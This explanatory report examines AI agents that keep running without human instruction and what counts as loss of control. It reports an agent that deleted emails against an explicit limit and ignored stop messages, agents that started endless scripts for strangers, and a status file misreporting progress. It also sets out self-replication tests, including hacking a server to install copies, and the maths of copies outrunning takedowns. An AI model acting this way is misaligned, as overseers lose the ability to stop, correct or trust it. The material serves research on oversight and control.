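# AI agents that keep running without human instruction: what counts as loss of control and how to measure it

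## What it means for an AI agent to run without human instruction

An AI agent is a language model in a program that lets it repeatedly use tools, see the results and choose its next action. A chatbot waits for a new message after each answer, but an agent with a task may run commands, edit files, send email and search the web for minutes or days before anyone types to it again. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic analysed millions of interactions between people and agents and found that its coding agent, Claude Code, was working autonomously for longer than before.

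People usually want an agent to run without human instruction, since one that needed an instruction for every step would save them little work. But many people also picture an agent acting with no person directing it when they hear "loss of control", a phrase with several competing definitions. Whether this counts as loss of control depends on what "no person" means, which isn't obvious.

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reports that the word "agent" has no standard definition and quotes two that leading companies use. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic defines them as systems in which language models direct their own processes and tool use, "maintaining control over how they accomplish tasks". Under Anthropic's definition, some control has passed to the model in every agent that works as intended. Neither definition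 covers how long the system runs or whether anybody can interrupt it.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a request. A user types the request, say to add a diagram to a document. The program around the model combines it with standing instructions, a list of available tools and a description of the computer, and sends the combined text, called the prompt, to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request to run a tool, such as a command that prints the contents of a file. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a message with no tool request. Codex then shows that message to the user and waits. A single turn, from the user's request to that message, can include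 hundreds of tool calls.

The program around the model is called the scaffold (many engineers say "harness"), and the text it keeps feeding back to the model is the context. The model does nothing between calls. Codex, for example, sends the full history with every request, so the server that runs the model needs no record of earlier requests. When an agent "keeps running", the scaffold, an ordinary program on some computer, keeps running and calling the model.

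When a long session nears the maximum context size, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version, a step called compaction, and the agent continues from that version. If the shorter version omits an instruction, the model no longer has access to it.

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) also counts the tools and the environment as parts of the agent, where the environment is the product, computer and files it works with. In its example, an agent files receipts from a business trip by reading each photo, entering the amount and submitting the claim. If the expense system flags a hotel charge as over the nightly cap, the agent might pause to ask whether it should look up the company's expense policy, then continue once the person says yes. The loop itself doesn't require this pause. The agent pauses because the model outputs a question or because the scaffold contains a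 rule such as "never submit without confirmation". Without either, the loop can run for a long time. Anthropic reports that its model Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days on the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Some scaffolds also start new turns on a timer, without a message from anyone.

An agent's operator (the "owner" in *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues) is the person who sets it up and has the authority to change or stop it. The provider is the company that supplies the model, or the computers on which the agent depends. Everyone else who can send the agent a message is a non-owner. *Agents of Chaos* describes a February 2026 study in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make a handful of agents misbehave. The agents ran around the clock on OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold, each on its own rented virtual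 machine with email, a chat account and the power to run commands. They did a good deal of what non-owners asked.

An operator can stop an agent by shutting down the scaffold. A provider can stop it by switching off the machine or refusing the model calls. However, no single company can cut off access to an open-weight model, because anyone can download its files and run them.

### Instructing, watching and stopping

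People who say that an agent runs "without a human" may mean that nobody is instructing it, that nobody is watching it, or that nobody can stop it. People probably conflate these conditions because they often occur together, but any one of them can occur without the other two.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels, each named after the user's remaining role. At the fifth, the user is an "observer" who can read the activity logs but cannot give input or change the agent's course, and whose only control is an emergency off-switch. Such an agent runs without human instruction, though a person can still watch and stop it. Claude Code's Plan Mode is a milder version that is already on the market. The user approves a whole plan at the start and need not say anything more, but can still step in at any point.

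People can stop watching an automated system while they still give it instructions and have the means to intervene. On August 1, 2012, an automated order router at the US brokerage Knight Capital malfunctioned. While processing 212 small customer orders, it sent millions of orders into the market over 45 minutes, which led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*. Automatic emails had identified an error before the market opened, but nobody at Knight acted on them. The SEC noted that Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, but that they gave the firm an opportunity to fix the problem before trading began. Customers were supplying instructions and the firm had the means to intervene, but nobody was paying attention to the emails, so the system was not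 being watched in any useful sense.

A human can be instructing and watching an agent and still be unable to stop it for several minutes, as happened to Summer Yue, an AI director at Meta, in February 2026. Yue had told an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until told. The inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and by Yue's account, reproduced in Willison (2026), the instruction was lost in the process. The agent began deleting emails and continued while Yue, watching from a phone, sent four messages in about three minutes, including a question about what it was doing and "STOP OPENCLAW". The deletions ended when Yue ran to the computer and stopped the agent there. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her as saying she "killed all the processes on the host".

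Yue's case also shows that there are two ways to stop an agent. One is to send a message telling it to stop, which works only if the message reaches the model's context and the model acts on it. The other is to end the process on the computer, which doesn't require the model's cooperation. The second option existed the whole time, but it was out of Yue's reach. A claim that "nobody can stop it" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who, from where and how fast.

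Watching an agent does not always reveal whether someone is instructing it. During the *Agents of Chaos* study, an operator saw two agents replying to each other, took it for an endless loop and shut one of them down. In fact, a user had been stepping in every few messages to prompt them to write more. Shapira and colleagues call the shutdown an overreaction. They later tried to create such loops on purpose, and in one attempt a non-owner asked an agent to keep updating a file and check whether it had gone stale. The agent started two background scripts with no rule for when to stop, then reported that the setup was complete. From then on, the scripts needed no instructions and nobody had to be watching. The operator could have ended them at any time, but only if they knew the scripts existed, so in this case stopping did depend on watching.

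### A scale of autonomy and what it leaves out

Researchers have proposed several scales for how autonomous an agent is. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Mirsky and colleagues, uses one from Mirsky's earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025). That scale adapts the levels used for self-driving cars to grade how far an agent makes decisions independently of a human teammate.

| Level | What the agent does | Mirsky's example |
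|---|---|---|
| L0, no autonomy | Follows a fixed sequence | A factory arm that repeats its motions even when the part is missing |
| L1, support | Supports actions that the human performs | A grammar checker that suggests corrections |
| L2, occasional autonomy | Acts alone on well-defined sub-tasks | A robot vacuum that needs help with new obstacles |
| L3, limited autonomy | Acts alone in some conditions and decides when to hand control back | A surgical robot that sutures but calls the surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding |
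| L4, full autonomy under constraints | Acts alone continuously, and the human can override it | A warehouse robot inside a fenced facility |
| L5, full autonomy | Acts alone in all conditions | A digital agronomist that runs a farm's planting, irrigation and harvest |

Shapira and colleagues place their own agents at L2. The agents could send email, run commands and manage files by themselves, but they did not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them and hand it back to the operator, which L3 requires. They were on day and night, in some cases with full administrator rights on their machine. But the scale does not measure running time, and the factory arm, which also runs all day without instruction, is at L0.

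Mirsky's scale also doesn't measure whether anyone can stop the agent. Mirsky mentions an override only at L4. At L5, Mirsky specifies that the agronomist does not require human oversight, but not whether a human could still shut it down. The scale omits this even though the same paper asks that human designers retain "ultimate control" as a basic safeguard. Feng and colleagues include an off-switch in the definition of their top level, so an agent whose off-switch has failed has no place on their scale. On either scale, the label "fully autonomous" is very little help in predicting what would happen if an operator tried to shut the agent down.

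### Software that already runs by itself

Software ran without human instruction long before language models existed. A mail server accepts and forwards messages for years without anyone telling it to, and a trading program places orders all day according to its rules. Nobody thinks a company has lost control of its mail server just because the server keeps running unattended.

The Morris worm is the standard example of a program that escaped its author's control. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer over a network. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released one on November 2, 1988 to demonstrate how weak network security was. It got in partly through software that runs continuously, including a widely used mail program that had a bug. The Second Circuit's *United States v. Morris* (1991), the appeals ruling that upheld his conviction, describes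 the design. The worm checked whether a computer already had a copy and, if so, was supposed to leave it alone. Morris worried that administrators would defeat this by having their machines give a false yes, so he had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it received a yes. He also designed each copy to die when its computer shut down, which typically happened every week or two. But he underestimated how often the worm would return to the same machine, so copies piled up much faster than shutdowns could clear them, and computers around the country slowed to a halt or crashed. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's history, *The 1988 Morris worm, the internet's first cyberattack*, estimates that the worm affected 6,000 of roughly 60,000 connected computers, though this figure is uncertain.

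Morris noticed the problem within hours and tried to stop the worm. He contacted a friend at Harvard, and an anonymous message with instructions for killing the worm went out over the network. Seeley's *A Tour of the Worm* lists Andy Sudduth of Harvard as posting it early on November 3. The worm had clogged the network so badly that the message arrived too late to help.

The worm's author could not recall it, but other people could still stop it on their own machines. Students at Berkeley wrote a patch. Lawrence Livermore stopped the worm by disconnecting its 825 unclassified computers, six of which ended up infected. Killing individual copies was less effective. Seeley records that at the University of Utah, reinfection drove up the load on one machine despite continuous efforts to kill the worms on it.

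The mail server and the worm both ran without new human instruction, but only the worm is a plausible case of lost control. Loss of control must therefore involve more than continued running. The worm had three other features that could matter. Its author wanted to stop it but had no working way to do so. It ran on computers where, as the Second Circuit stressed, he had no account and no authority. The people responsible for those computers did not know at first that it was there. Each feature is central to some definition of loss of control now in use, but the worm had all three, so we cannot tell from this case which one matters.

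Yue's agent acted against an explicit limit and for a few minutes did not stop when told to, but its operator knew about it from the start. Knight's router is even harder to classify. It was the firm's own program, doing the kind of work the firm had installed it to do, but for 45 minutes it did something nobody at the firm wanted.

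## Why an agent does not stop

Since the model does nothing between calls, continued running needs an explanation. An agent keeps acting only while four conditions hold together:

1. Something triggers the next step.
2. The agent has not reached an end condition, meaning a rule that tells it or its scaffold that the work is over and it must stop.
3. Resources last. The agent needs model calls and a computer to run on, and somebody has to pay for both.
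4. Nobody stops it.

If any one of these conditions fails, the agent stops acting. For most agents, the third depends on the operator paying the bill, although some agents now try to cover their own costs, as a later section describes. The other three often hold without anyone intending it, for example when an operator leaves a default setting on, or gives an instruction that doesn't say when to stop, and then turns to other things.

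### What starts the next step

Within a turn, the agent loop triggers each next step. When the turn ends, an ordinary coding agent waits for a person to start another. OpenClaw, the scaffold that Yue and *Agents of Chaos* used, can also start a turn in other ways.

In the version that OpenClaw documented in April 2026, a timer called the heartbeat started a turn every 30 minutes by default, or every hour for operators who logged in through Anthropic. The scaffold sent the model a fixed prompt, which told it to follow the checklist in a file called HEARTBEAT.md and to answer with a set code if nothing needed attention. The scaffold dropped that answer, so an agent on the 30-minute setting could run 48 turns in a day without the operator seeing any of them. By default, the timer also ran through the night. Emptying the checklist cancelled the turns, but if the operator deleted the file, the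 turns continued and the model decided what to do.

A scheduled job, or cron job (named after the Unix scheduler), starts a turn at a chosen time, such as 7 a.m. every day for a morning briefing. OpenClaw has since made heartbeats part of this system. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, a guide from November 2026, first-time setup now creates one job called "Proactive check", which runs every 30 minutes by default and which the operator can edit or permanently delete. Events can also start jobs. OpenClaw's *Automation schedules* describes jobs that start when a particular command finishes or whenever a long-running command prints new output.

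The scheduler runs outside the model, as part of the scaffold. It keeps its jobs in a database, so they survive a restart, as OpenClaw's *How automations work* explains. The scheduler can give an agent another turn half an hour after the agent has finished everything on its list and reported that it is done.

The third trigger is a message from another agent. If agent A's message starts a turn for agent B, and B's reply starts a turn for A, the two can in principle keep each other running without a timer. OpenClaw's messaging tool limits these exchanges to five alternating replies, and the agent that receives the message can end the exchange sooner (*Session Tools*). This limit does not apply when agents talk in an ordinary chat channel, as they did in *Agents of Chaos*.

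Anthropic now offers much the same in Claude Code. The command /loop repeats a prompt, for example to check on a software deployment. The user can fix the interval or let the model choose each delay, between one minute and one hour. Anthropic's *Automate work with routines* describes routines, which run on Anthropic's servers and so continue when the user's laptop is closed. A routine can start on a schedule (at most once an hour), on a call from another program, or on an event in a code repository. It runs without approval prompts.

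### What counts as finished

*LoopTrap* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways that agents generally determine they are done. The scaffold can ask the model whether the task is complete, assume it is when the model stops requesting tools (as Codex does), or rely on an outside check such as a software test or a person's approval. Most products use one of the first two, so the agent stops when the model judges that the task is complete.

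Misleading text can easily upset an agent's judgement of whether it has finished. Xu and colleagues tested eight models on 60 tasks with simulated tools, planting misleading text in the material the agents read. Even with simple, fixed texts, the agents took on average 2.33 times as many steps as they otherwise would have. Tasks with a checkable answer, such as mathematics problems, were less affected than open-ended ones. These were deliberate attacks, but the weakness probably matters without an attacker too, because a task such as "research this topic" has no obvious last step.

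*Agents of Chaos* describes an agent that kept answering emails it had already answered. Its operators had told it to check its email and respond when appropriate. A human assistant would have assumed that one reply was enough, but nobody had told the agent so. The operators first asked it to devise its own way of tracking replies, and eventually restricted it to unread emails. Shapira and colleagues report that getting this one instruction right took several days.

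When a turn ends properly, the schedule that started it still continues. OpenClaw, for instance, cuts off a separate scheduled run after 60 minutes unless the operator sets another limit, but the job stays on the schedule and runs again. The series of turns needs its own end condition, and products differ in what they provide.

| Feature | What starts a turn | What ends the series if no person does |
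|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw recurring job | A fixed interval or a calendar pattern | Ten failed runs in a row; the agent can also delete its own job |
| OpenClaw stream watcher | New output from a long-running command | Five runs of the command in a row that each last under a minute |
| Claude Code /loop | A fixed interval, or a delay that the model chooses | Seven days; the model can end a self-paced loop earlier |
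| Claude Code routine | A schedule, a call from another program or a repository event | No expiry listed; a daily cap limits the number of runs |

OpenClaw added the ten-failure rule in *v2026.8.1*. The rule catches broken jobs, but a job that works and is no longer needed can run indefinitely unless the agent deletes it. Anthropic's seven-day limit also covers unneeded jobs. Anthropic says the limit "bounds how long a forgotten loop can run". If a model in Claude Code neither schedules its next turn nor ends the loop, the scaffold wakes it once more about 20 minutes later. If the model again does neither, the loop ends.

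### Attempts to create an endless loop

*Agents of Chaos* tested whether ordinary requests could keep agents busy forever. Four of the six agents in the study used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The agents could edit any file in their workspace, including their own instructions. Strangers could also message them directly, which Shapira and colleagues acknowledge goes against OpenClaw's security advice. The researchers looked for single examples of failure and did not estimate rates, so the results show what can happen but very little about how often it does.

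A non-owner made four attempts, using two of the Kimi agents, Ash and Flux. In the first, the non-owner asked Ash to keep checking for recently changed files until nothing had changed, and Ash did so for about three minutes and stopped. The second produced the two endless background scripts described earlier. When the non-owner asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly listed the problems, including wasted resources and processes that would be hard to kill later. It then left both scripts running and offered to build a more scalable version.

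In the third attempt, Ash contacted Flux to compare notes on their projects. Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code to compare with the supposed copy. After about six minutes, Flux resolved the confusion and ended the conversation.

For the fourth, the non-owner told both agents to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. They went well beyond this and designed a protocol for coordinating agents. Flux also created a scheduled job, again with no end condition, to check for Ash's messages.

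In the first version of their paper, Shapira and colleagues wrote that this last exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments in which providers count usage. They also wrote that the operator eventually intervened. According to their corrected online version, the exchange lasted about one hour, on February 8, and the agents then shut down their own relay jobs. Using only 60,000 tokens in nine days would have been a little odd in any case, since OpenClaw estimates that a single heartbeat with the full conversation history takes around 100,000.

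The correction weakens the evidence that agents can't recognise when to stop. Nine days of chatter that a human had to end would have suggested they can't, but the agents ended it themselves after an hour, which suggests, if anything, that they sometimes can. The background scripts are now the stronger evidence of activity without an end, and no model was involved in running them.

Other findings also suggest that the agents seldom started and sustained their own work. People initiated most of what the agents did. Heartbeats and scheduled jobs would have let an agent write itself a list of steps and work through it turn by turn, but the agents almost never did this. They asked for detailed instructions even when an operator had told them to act autonomously. Software faults may be part of the reason, because scheduled jobs often failed to run until an upgrade on February 10. But Shapira and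 colleagues saw no increase in such self-directed work after the upgrade, except where an operator explicitly asked for it. The supposed loop that inspired the experiments, described earlier, also depended on a person's prompts.

These findings may already be out of date. The agents of early 2026 had to come up with the idea of scheduling their own next turn, whereas a self-paced loop in Claude Code prompts the model to do so every time. OpenClaw has added a similar command.

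### Agents whose operators have lost interest

Good accounts of forgotten agents are hard to find, perhaps because people can't write about agents they don't remember. The closest is Ashita Orbis' blog post *The Container That Forgot to Stop*, about an OpenClaw agent that ran on a laptop inside a container, a sealed-off environment for software. After two weeks of structured monitoring, the operator deliberately stopped interacting with the agent and, for the next 23 days, only glanced at the summaries it posted to a chat channel. The post is the only source for this case, and the neglect was partly an experiment, but the post records what the agent did in unusual detail.

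The agent had written itself a rule against stagnation. After three heartbeats without progress it had to review its goals, after five it had to pick a new goal, and after ten it had to ask for human help. Almost any action counted as progress, so its stagnation score stayed at zero even while it spent 25 heartbeats in a row posting replies from the same templates to the same three threads on a forum for AI agents. The rule never came close to making it ask for help. The agent then wrote "This is a runaway loop" and moved on to other work, but similar repetition turned up again later. Such a rule is nearly the opposite of an end condition, because under it, having nothing to do counts as a fault.

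Around March 5, 2026, the subscription that paid for the model ran out. That removed the third condition, and the agent stopped acting, but its timer kept calling the model every ten minutes, and the provider refused each call. When the operator looked two days later, the agent's status file still read "PROGRESS CONTINUOUS". The operator then shut the container down. OpenClaw later added a ten-failure rule aimed at this kind of leftover timer. The rule would not have stopped the forum posts, because each of those runs succeeded.

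In organisations, jobs also seem to keep running after their owners leave. OpenClaw's *Manage automations* tells administrators to note, before upgrading, every job "whose human owner has left". If the owner's profile has been deleted, the next run doesn't start, but until then the job presumably continues. The guide gives no figure for such jobs, but its developer probably wouldn't have written the instruction if they never occurred.

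Operators can also believe they have stopped an agent when they haven't. Deleting a conversation in OpenClaw does not delete the jobs linked to it, though the confirmation message includes a warning about this. In Claude Code, pressing Ctrl+C twice to leave a background session does not stop a self-paced loop waiting there. According to Anthropic, pressing Esc first does stop it. In these cases the fourth condition holds because of a misunderstanding, and the operator has no reason to check.

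### A live process, a deciding agent and a goal

How long the agent on the laptop ran by itself depends on what counts as running. The container was up for 25 days, but a model answered the agent's calls for only about 23 of them. How much of that time the agent spent pursuing a goal depends on whether posting 25 near-identical forum replies counts.

Each of these three quantities needs its own evidence. A process list shows that a program is running, but not whether a model is choosing the actions, and often no model is. Ash's two scripts, for example, were plain loops. Nous Research's *Scheduled Tasks (Cron)* describes a feature of Hermes Agent, another scaffold, called "no-agent mode", which runs a script on a schedule without any model.

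Successful model calls are better evidence that an agent is still deciding. But a heartbeat in which the model replies that nothing needs attention is also a successful call, and an agent could make 48 of those a day without pursuing anything. Someone has to read what the agent did and compare it with the agent's purpose to find out whether it has a goal. The agent's own reports are a poor substitute, as the stagnation score shows. The agent may also have a goal that nobody set. Ash and Flux were clearly working towards a goal when they designed their protocol, but the non-owner had only asked them to keep up a conversation.

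An operator may also mistakenly conclude that an agent has stopped because they see no sign of a process. OpenClaw warns against this, because the window in which someone started a run can be empty while the run continues elsewhere in the scaffold. Disabling a watcher prevents the scaffold from restarting it, but the command may still be running.

Measuring whether an agent runs "without instruction" also requires a record of what triggered each turn. Without that record, activity triggered by a timer, another agent or a person typing every few messages can look very similar, which is why Flux was shut down by mistake.

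An agent that is still making decisions might respond to an attempt to stop it, whereas a leftover script will keep doing the same thing until somebody kills it.

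## Agents that pay for themselves and copy themselves

The forgotten agent on the laptop stopped acting when the subscription that paid for its model ran out. Many abandoned agents probably end this way, since people have little reason to keep paying for an agent they have lost interest in. An agent that earned its own money could keep running after its owner lost interest. If it could also copy itself to other machines, shutting down the original machine would not stop it. Developers and researchers have tried to build agents that do each of these things, and so far the agents have been much better at copying themselves than at earning money.

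### Self-sovereign agents

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, define a self-sovereign agent by four properties:

- **Operational independence.** It carries out tasks without real-time human oversight.
- **Resource autonomy.** It obtains and spends enough money or computing credit to keep itself running, with no fixed human sponsor.
- **Persistence.** It can move, copy or restart itself on different infrastructure, so that no single actor can easily shut it down.
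- **Adaptive capability.** It can change its behaviour, strategies or tools when conditions change.

Many ordinary agents already have operational independence, including any agent that runs a scheduled job overnight. Under this definition, an agent is persistent only if it survives by moving or copying itself, so an agent that just ignored a message telling it to stop would not qualify.

None of the four properties requires the agent to choose its own goals or act against its developer. Qu and colleagues limit their analysis to agents that pursue an objective the developer set, such as steady revenue. A developer could launch such an agent for profit or as an experiment, then leave it running unsupervised. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that no fully self-sovereign agent existed as of April 2026, but they consider one a near-term possibility. They describe four levels of progress toward one.

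| Level | What the agent can do | How to shut it down |
|---|---|---|
| 1, tool-assisted | Uses tools over many steps, while a sponsor supplies the accounts, computers and money | End the process or revoke its credentials |
| 2, economically self-sustained | Holds its own money and covers its own costs | Shut down the machine or account it runs on, whatever its balance |
| 3, replication-persistent | Starts copies on new machines and passes on its keys, policies and memory | Remove copies faster than new ones appear |
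| 4, fully self-sovereign | Also rewrites and tests its own strategies, tools and code | As at level 3, except that the agent can change tactics in response |

The step from level 2 to level 3 matters most for shutdown. A level 2 agent stops when its host switches off the server, even if it has a large balance. To shut down a level 3 agent, somebody has to find all its copies, which different companies may host.

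The developer may still have some control over a level 3 agent through its money. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements. Each copy can have its own wallet, all copies can share one wallet with the developer, or each copy can keep a private wallet and pay the developer a tax on its surplus. With a shared wallet, the developer can hinder the copies by withdrawing the funds. Qu and colleagues expect the shared and taxed arrangements to appear first because they bring the developer income. If each copy has its own wallet and pays no tax, the developer has neither control nor income, and it is unclear who is responsible for the agent, which a later section discusses.

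### Earning more than it costs to run

An agent reaches level 2 when its expected revenue over some period, such as a week, is at least equal to its operating cost over the same period. Qu and colleagues write this as:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is expected revenue. The costs on the right are, in order, model calls, outside tools, rented computers and storage, transaction fees, and waste from failed attempts. The condition is about averages, so an agent that barely meets it could still run out of money in a bad week and would also need a reserve.

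Qu and colleagues cite a developer's report that an agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 within a week. They also cite the Chinese company MiniMax, which says an agent using its M2.5 model costs about $1 an hour to run. As a rough illustration, suppose one agent had those earnings and that running cost. It would earn $28.57 a day and spend $24, leaving $4.57. If the $1 an hour covers only the model, that $4.57 has to pay for the server, tools, fees and failed attempts.

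The example favors the agent by assuming that a cheap model could have earned as much as whichever model wrote the posts, and that the second week would go as well as the first. Still, earnings and running costs are close enough that a modest fall in model prices could change whether the agent can pay for itself, and Qu and colleagues report that running costs are dropping quickly.

### Copying faster than anyone can shut it down

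The threshold for level 3 compares two rates. The spawn rate is the number of new working copies that each existing copy starts per day. The takedown rate is the fraction of running copies that somebody finds and shuts down per day. Qu and colleagues consider persistence practical when:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

In another illustrative case, each copy starts an average of 0.5 new copies a day and faces an average of 0.3 takedowns a day. The average number of copies then grows by about 22% a day and doubles roughly every three and a half days. Many lines of copies still die out early, and the average grows because a few lines become very large. If the agent starts as one copy, a single takedown on the first day can end the line.

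A standard model of population growth, the birth-death model, gives the probability of this. Call the probability that a line starting from one copy eventually dies out *q*. The next event in that copy's life is a takedown with probability 0.3/0.8, or 0.375, and otherwise a new copy, with probability 0.625. A takedown ends the line. If there is a new copy, two lines exist and both have to die out, which has probability *q*². So:

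q = 0.375 + 0.625q²

The solutions are 1 and 0.6. When the spawn rate is higher than the takedown rate, the smaller solution is the right one, and it equals the takedown rate divided by the spawn rate, 0.3/0.5. The line therefore has a 60% chance of dying out even though it is above the threshold. If the spawn rate is equal to or below the takedown rate, the line is certain to die out, though it may take a while.

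An agent that starts with more copies is much more likely to survive. If it starts with five, all five lines have to fail, and the probability of that is 0.6 to the fifth power, or about 8%. Takedowns are therefore most useful in the first days, when people are least likely to know the copies exist.

The two thresholds are also connected, because an agent that pays for itself has to buy the computing power for each copy. One that only breaks even can't afford any copies. Suppose starting a copy costs $24, one day's running cost. The agent in the earlier example, with $4.57 a day to spare, could afford one copy about every five days, a spawn rate of 0.19. That is below the takedown rate of 0.3, so the line would certainly die out. To fund 0.5 copies a day, the agent would need a surplus of $12 a day.

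### When all the copies depend on one company

The birth-death model assumes that copies live and die independently of each other. Many agents would break this assumption because their copies would all depend on the same commercial model. Such an agent copies only its scaffold, with its instructions, memory and keys, and the copy calls the model over the internet. Other agents could also copy the model's weights, the large files that hold the trained model, and run them on the new machine.

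If an agent copies only its scaffold and not the model's weights, every copy stops when the company hosting the model cuts off access. For this reason, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) mostly tested open-weight models in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They point out that if an agent relied on OpenAI's o1, the original and its copy would both stop when OpenAI shut down the server.

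Having many copies doesn't protect a line of agents if a single event can stop them all. In the model where copies fail independently, a line that has reached 400 copies has practically no chance of dying out. But if there is a 1% chance each day that the model provider recognises the agents and blocks them all, the line has less than a 3% chance of lasting a year, however quickly it grows. Losing a shared wallet or a single cloud host could also stop every copy. The agents can reduce this risk by spreading over several providers, or avoid relying on a model company by running an open-weight model on machines that different companies own.

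In reality, both rates would also change as the number of copies grows. Copies that do the same kind of work compete for the same customers, which lowers each copy's revenue, and a large population is more likely to attract attention than a small one. A population that is above the threshold today might therefore fall below it by the time it reaches a thousand copies.

### Agents that have tried to earn a living

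Automaton, an open-source agent from Conway Research, is meant to reach level 2 and beyond. Its developers define it as an agent that runs continuously, improves itself and replicates with no human operator, and they write, "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." It holds a cryptocurrency wallet, which suits an agent because controlling the money requires a secret key but no verified human identity. With the wallet it can rent computers, buy domain names and pay for its own model calls.

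TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) summarises a February 2026 interview in which its creator, Sigil Wen, described the early results. Wen said that thousands of automatons were running, and that many were checking for new versions of their own software and deciding whether to upgrade. They were also using up server credits within minutes. Wen was buying the credits $1,000 at a time and had maxed out personal credit cards. Wen was vague about how the agents make money, arguing that a profitable agent, like a human trader, would not advertise its strategy.

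The only sums in the interview summary are ones that Wen paid, and in a later note on the project's page Wen mentions buying more servers for the agents. This suggests that the automatons had a human sponsor, and that the thousands of running agents are evidence of demand for free computing power more than of self-sufficiency. Some automatons may well have turned a profit, and Wen expected most to fail and a few to do very well.

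*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) is more informative because it reports its agents' failures in detail. Six agents, using different models, ran on a modified version of OpenClaw for about twelve weeks with no assigned task. They started with a balance of $600, every model call reduced it, and an agent that ran out would count as dead.

No agent earned enough to keep running before the money ran out. Early on, one agent spent most of its daily budget on heartbeats, which came every five minutes through the night and cost a few cents each. From May 9, Masumori and colleagues kept the agents running with an allowance of $15 a day. On Day 85, in mid-June, a stranger paid $5, a third of one day's allowance, for a book of essays that an agent called sami had compiled and put on sale about six days earlier. This was the first money any agent had earned independently.

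The agents produced work easily. One composed more than a thousand pieces of music, and each ran its own social media account. Masumori and colleagues attribute the lack of income partly to phone checks and tests for human users, which keep agents from opening accounts online, and partly to the agents' own limitations. They found that models which solve assigned problems well are much worse at finding problems whose solution would help them survive. Humans created the agents' accounts, repaired failures and could halt any agent at any time.

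The agents' interest in surviving was also not spontaneous. OpenClaw's standard instructions to agents were not to pursue self-preservation, replication or resources. Masumori and colleagues removed that rule in late April and told the agents that they were artificial life. Self-initiated activity then rose steeply, and the researchers say they can't cleanly separate the effect of the new instructions from that of the agents' own development.

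Qu and colleagues also cite the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 benchmark of complete freelance projects such as architectural designs and video games. The agents they mention succeeded at 2.5% of the projects. That result predates more than a year of new models, so it is not a good estimate for agents at the end of 2026. Even an up-to-date success rate wouldn't measure profit, because an agent can finish a job and still spend more on model calls than the client pays. Qu and colleagues found no comprehensive benchmark that measures revenue and cost together.

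They also argue that an agent doesn't need to be good at most paid work to survive. It could do one narrow kind of job, or stay shut down except when it can earn money. This is correct in principle, but neither Automaton nor OpenLife has documented an agent that found such a niche.

### Tests of self-replication

Researchers have more evidence about copying. Pan and colleagues at Fudan University gave 32 models the same scaffold and asked each agent to create a separate, running copy of itself on another device it could access. Each had ten attempts, and 11 of the 32 succeeded at least once. Larger models tended to do better, with success rates rising from 10% at 14 billion parameters to 70% at 123 billion. The agents were not given step-by-step instructions, but they did not have to break into anything or pay for the second device.

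Tests define self-replication differently, so a headline that an AI "can replicate" may mean that it copied a local file or that it copied itself to another machine. *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark, counts both, though it notes that the second is much harder and riskier. It reports success on 65% of its combinations of model and task.

In RepliBench, a benchmark from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues divided replication into 86 tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out, copying onto new computers and staying there for long periods. They tested five leading models in 2025 and found no credible threat, but the models succeeded at many of the tasks and were improving rapidly. According to AISI, the benchmark works best as evidence that a model can't replicate. A model that can't do the tasks probably can't replicate, but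 one that can do them all might still fail to combine them.

Success rates on AISI's replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. AISI still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because they struggled to gain and keep access to new computers.

In May 2026 the research group Palisade published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al., 2026), which tested the whole sequence of self-replication. The researchers told agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, install a copy of a model and its scaffold there, and get the copy working. Some agents refused, so the success rate depends on whether refusals are counted.

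| Model | Success when the agent did not refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 (14%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0 of 50 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (open-weight) | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |

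Only the Qwen models copied themselves. Claude and GPT agents have no access to their own weights, so Air and colleagues had them install Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. A Claude agent therefore installed a weaker model, which would presumably copy itself at Qwen's rate, not Claude's. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that Palisade also built a simulator, in which Opus produced 13,000 copies within twelve hours. The simulator assumes an unlimited supply of targets, and if it gives every copy Opus's success rate, it also assumes that Opus can copy its own weights.

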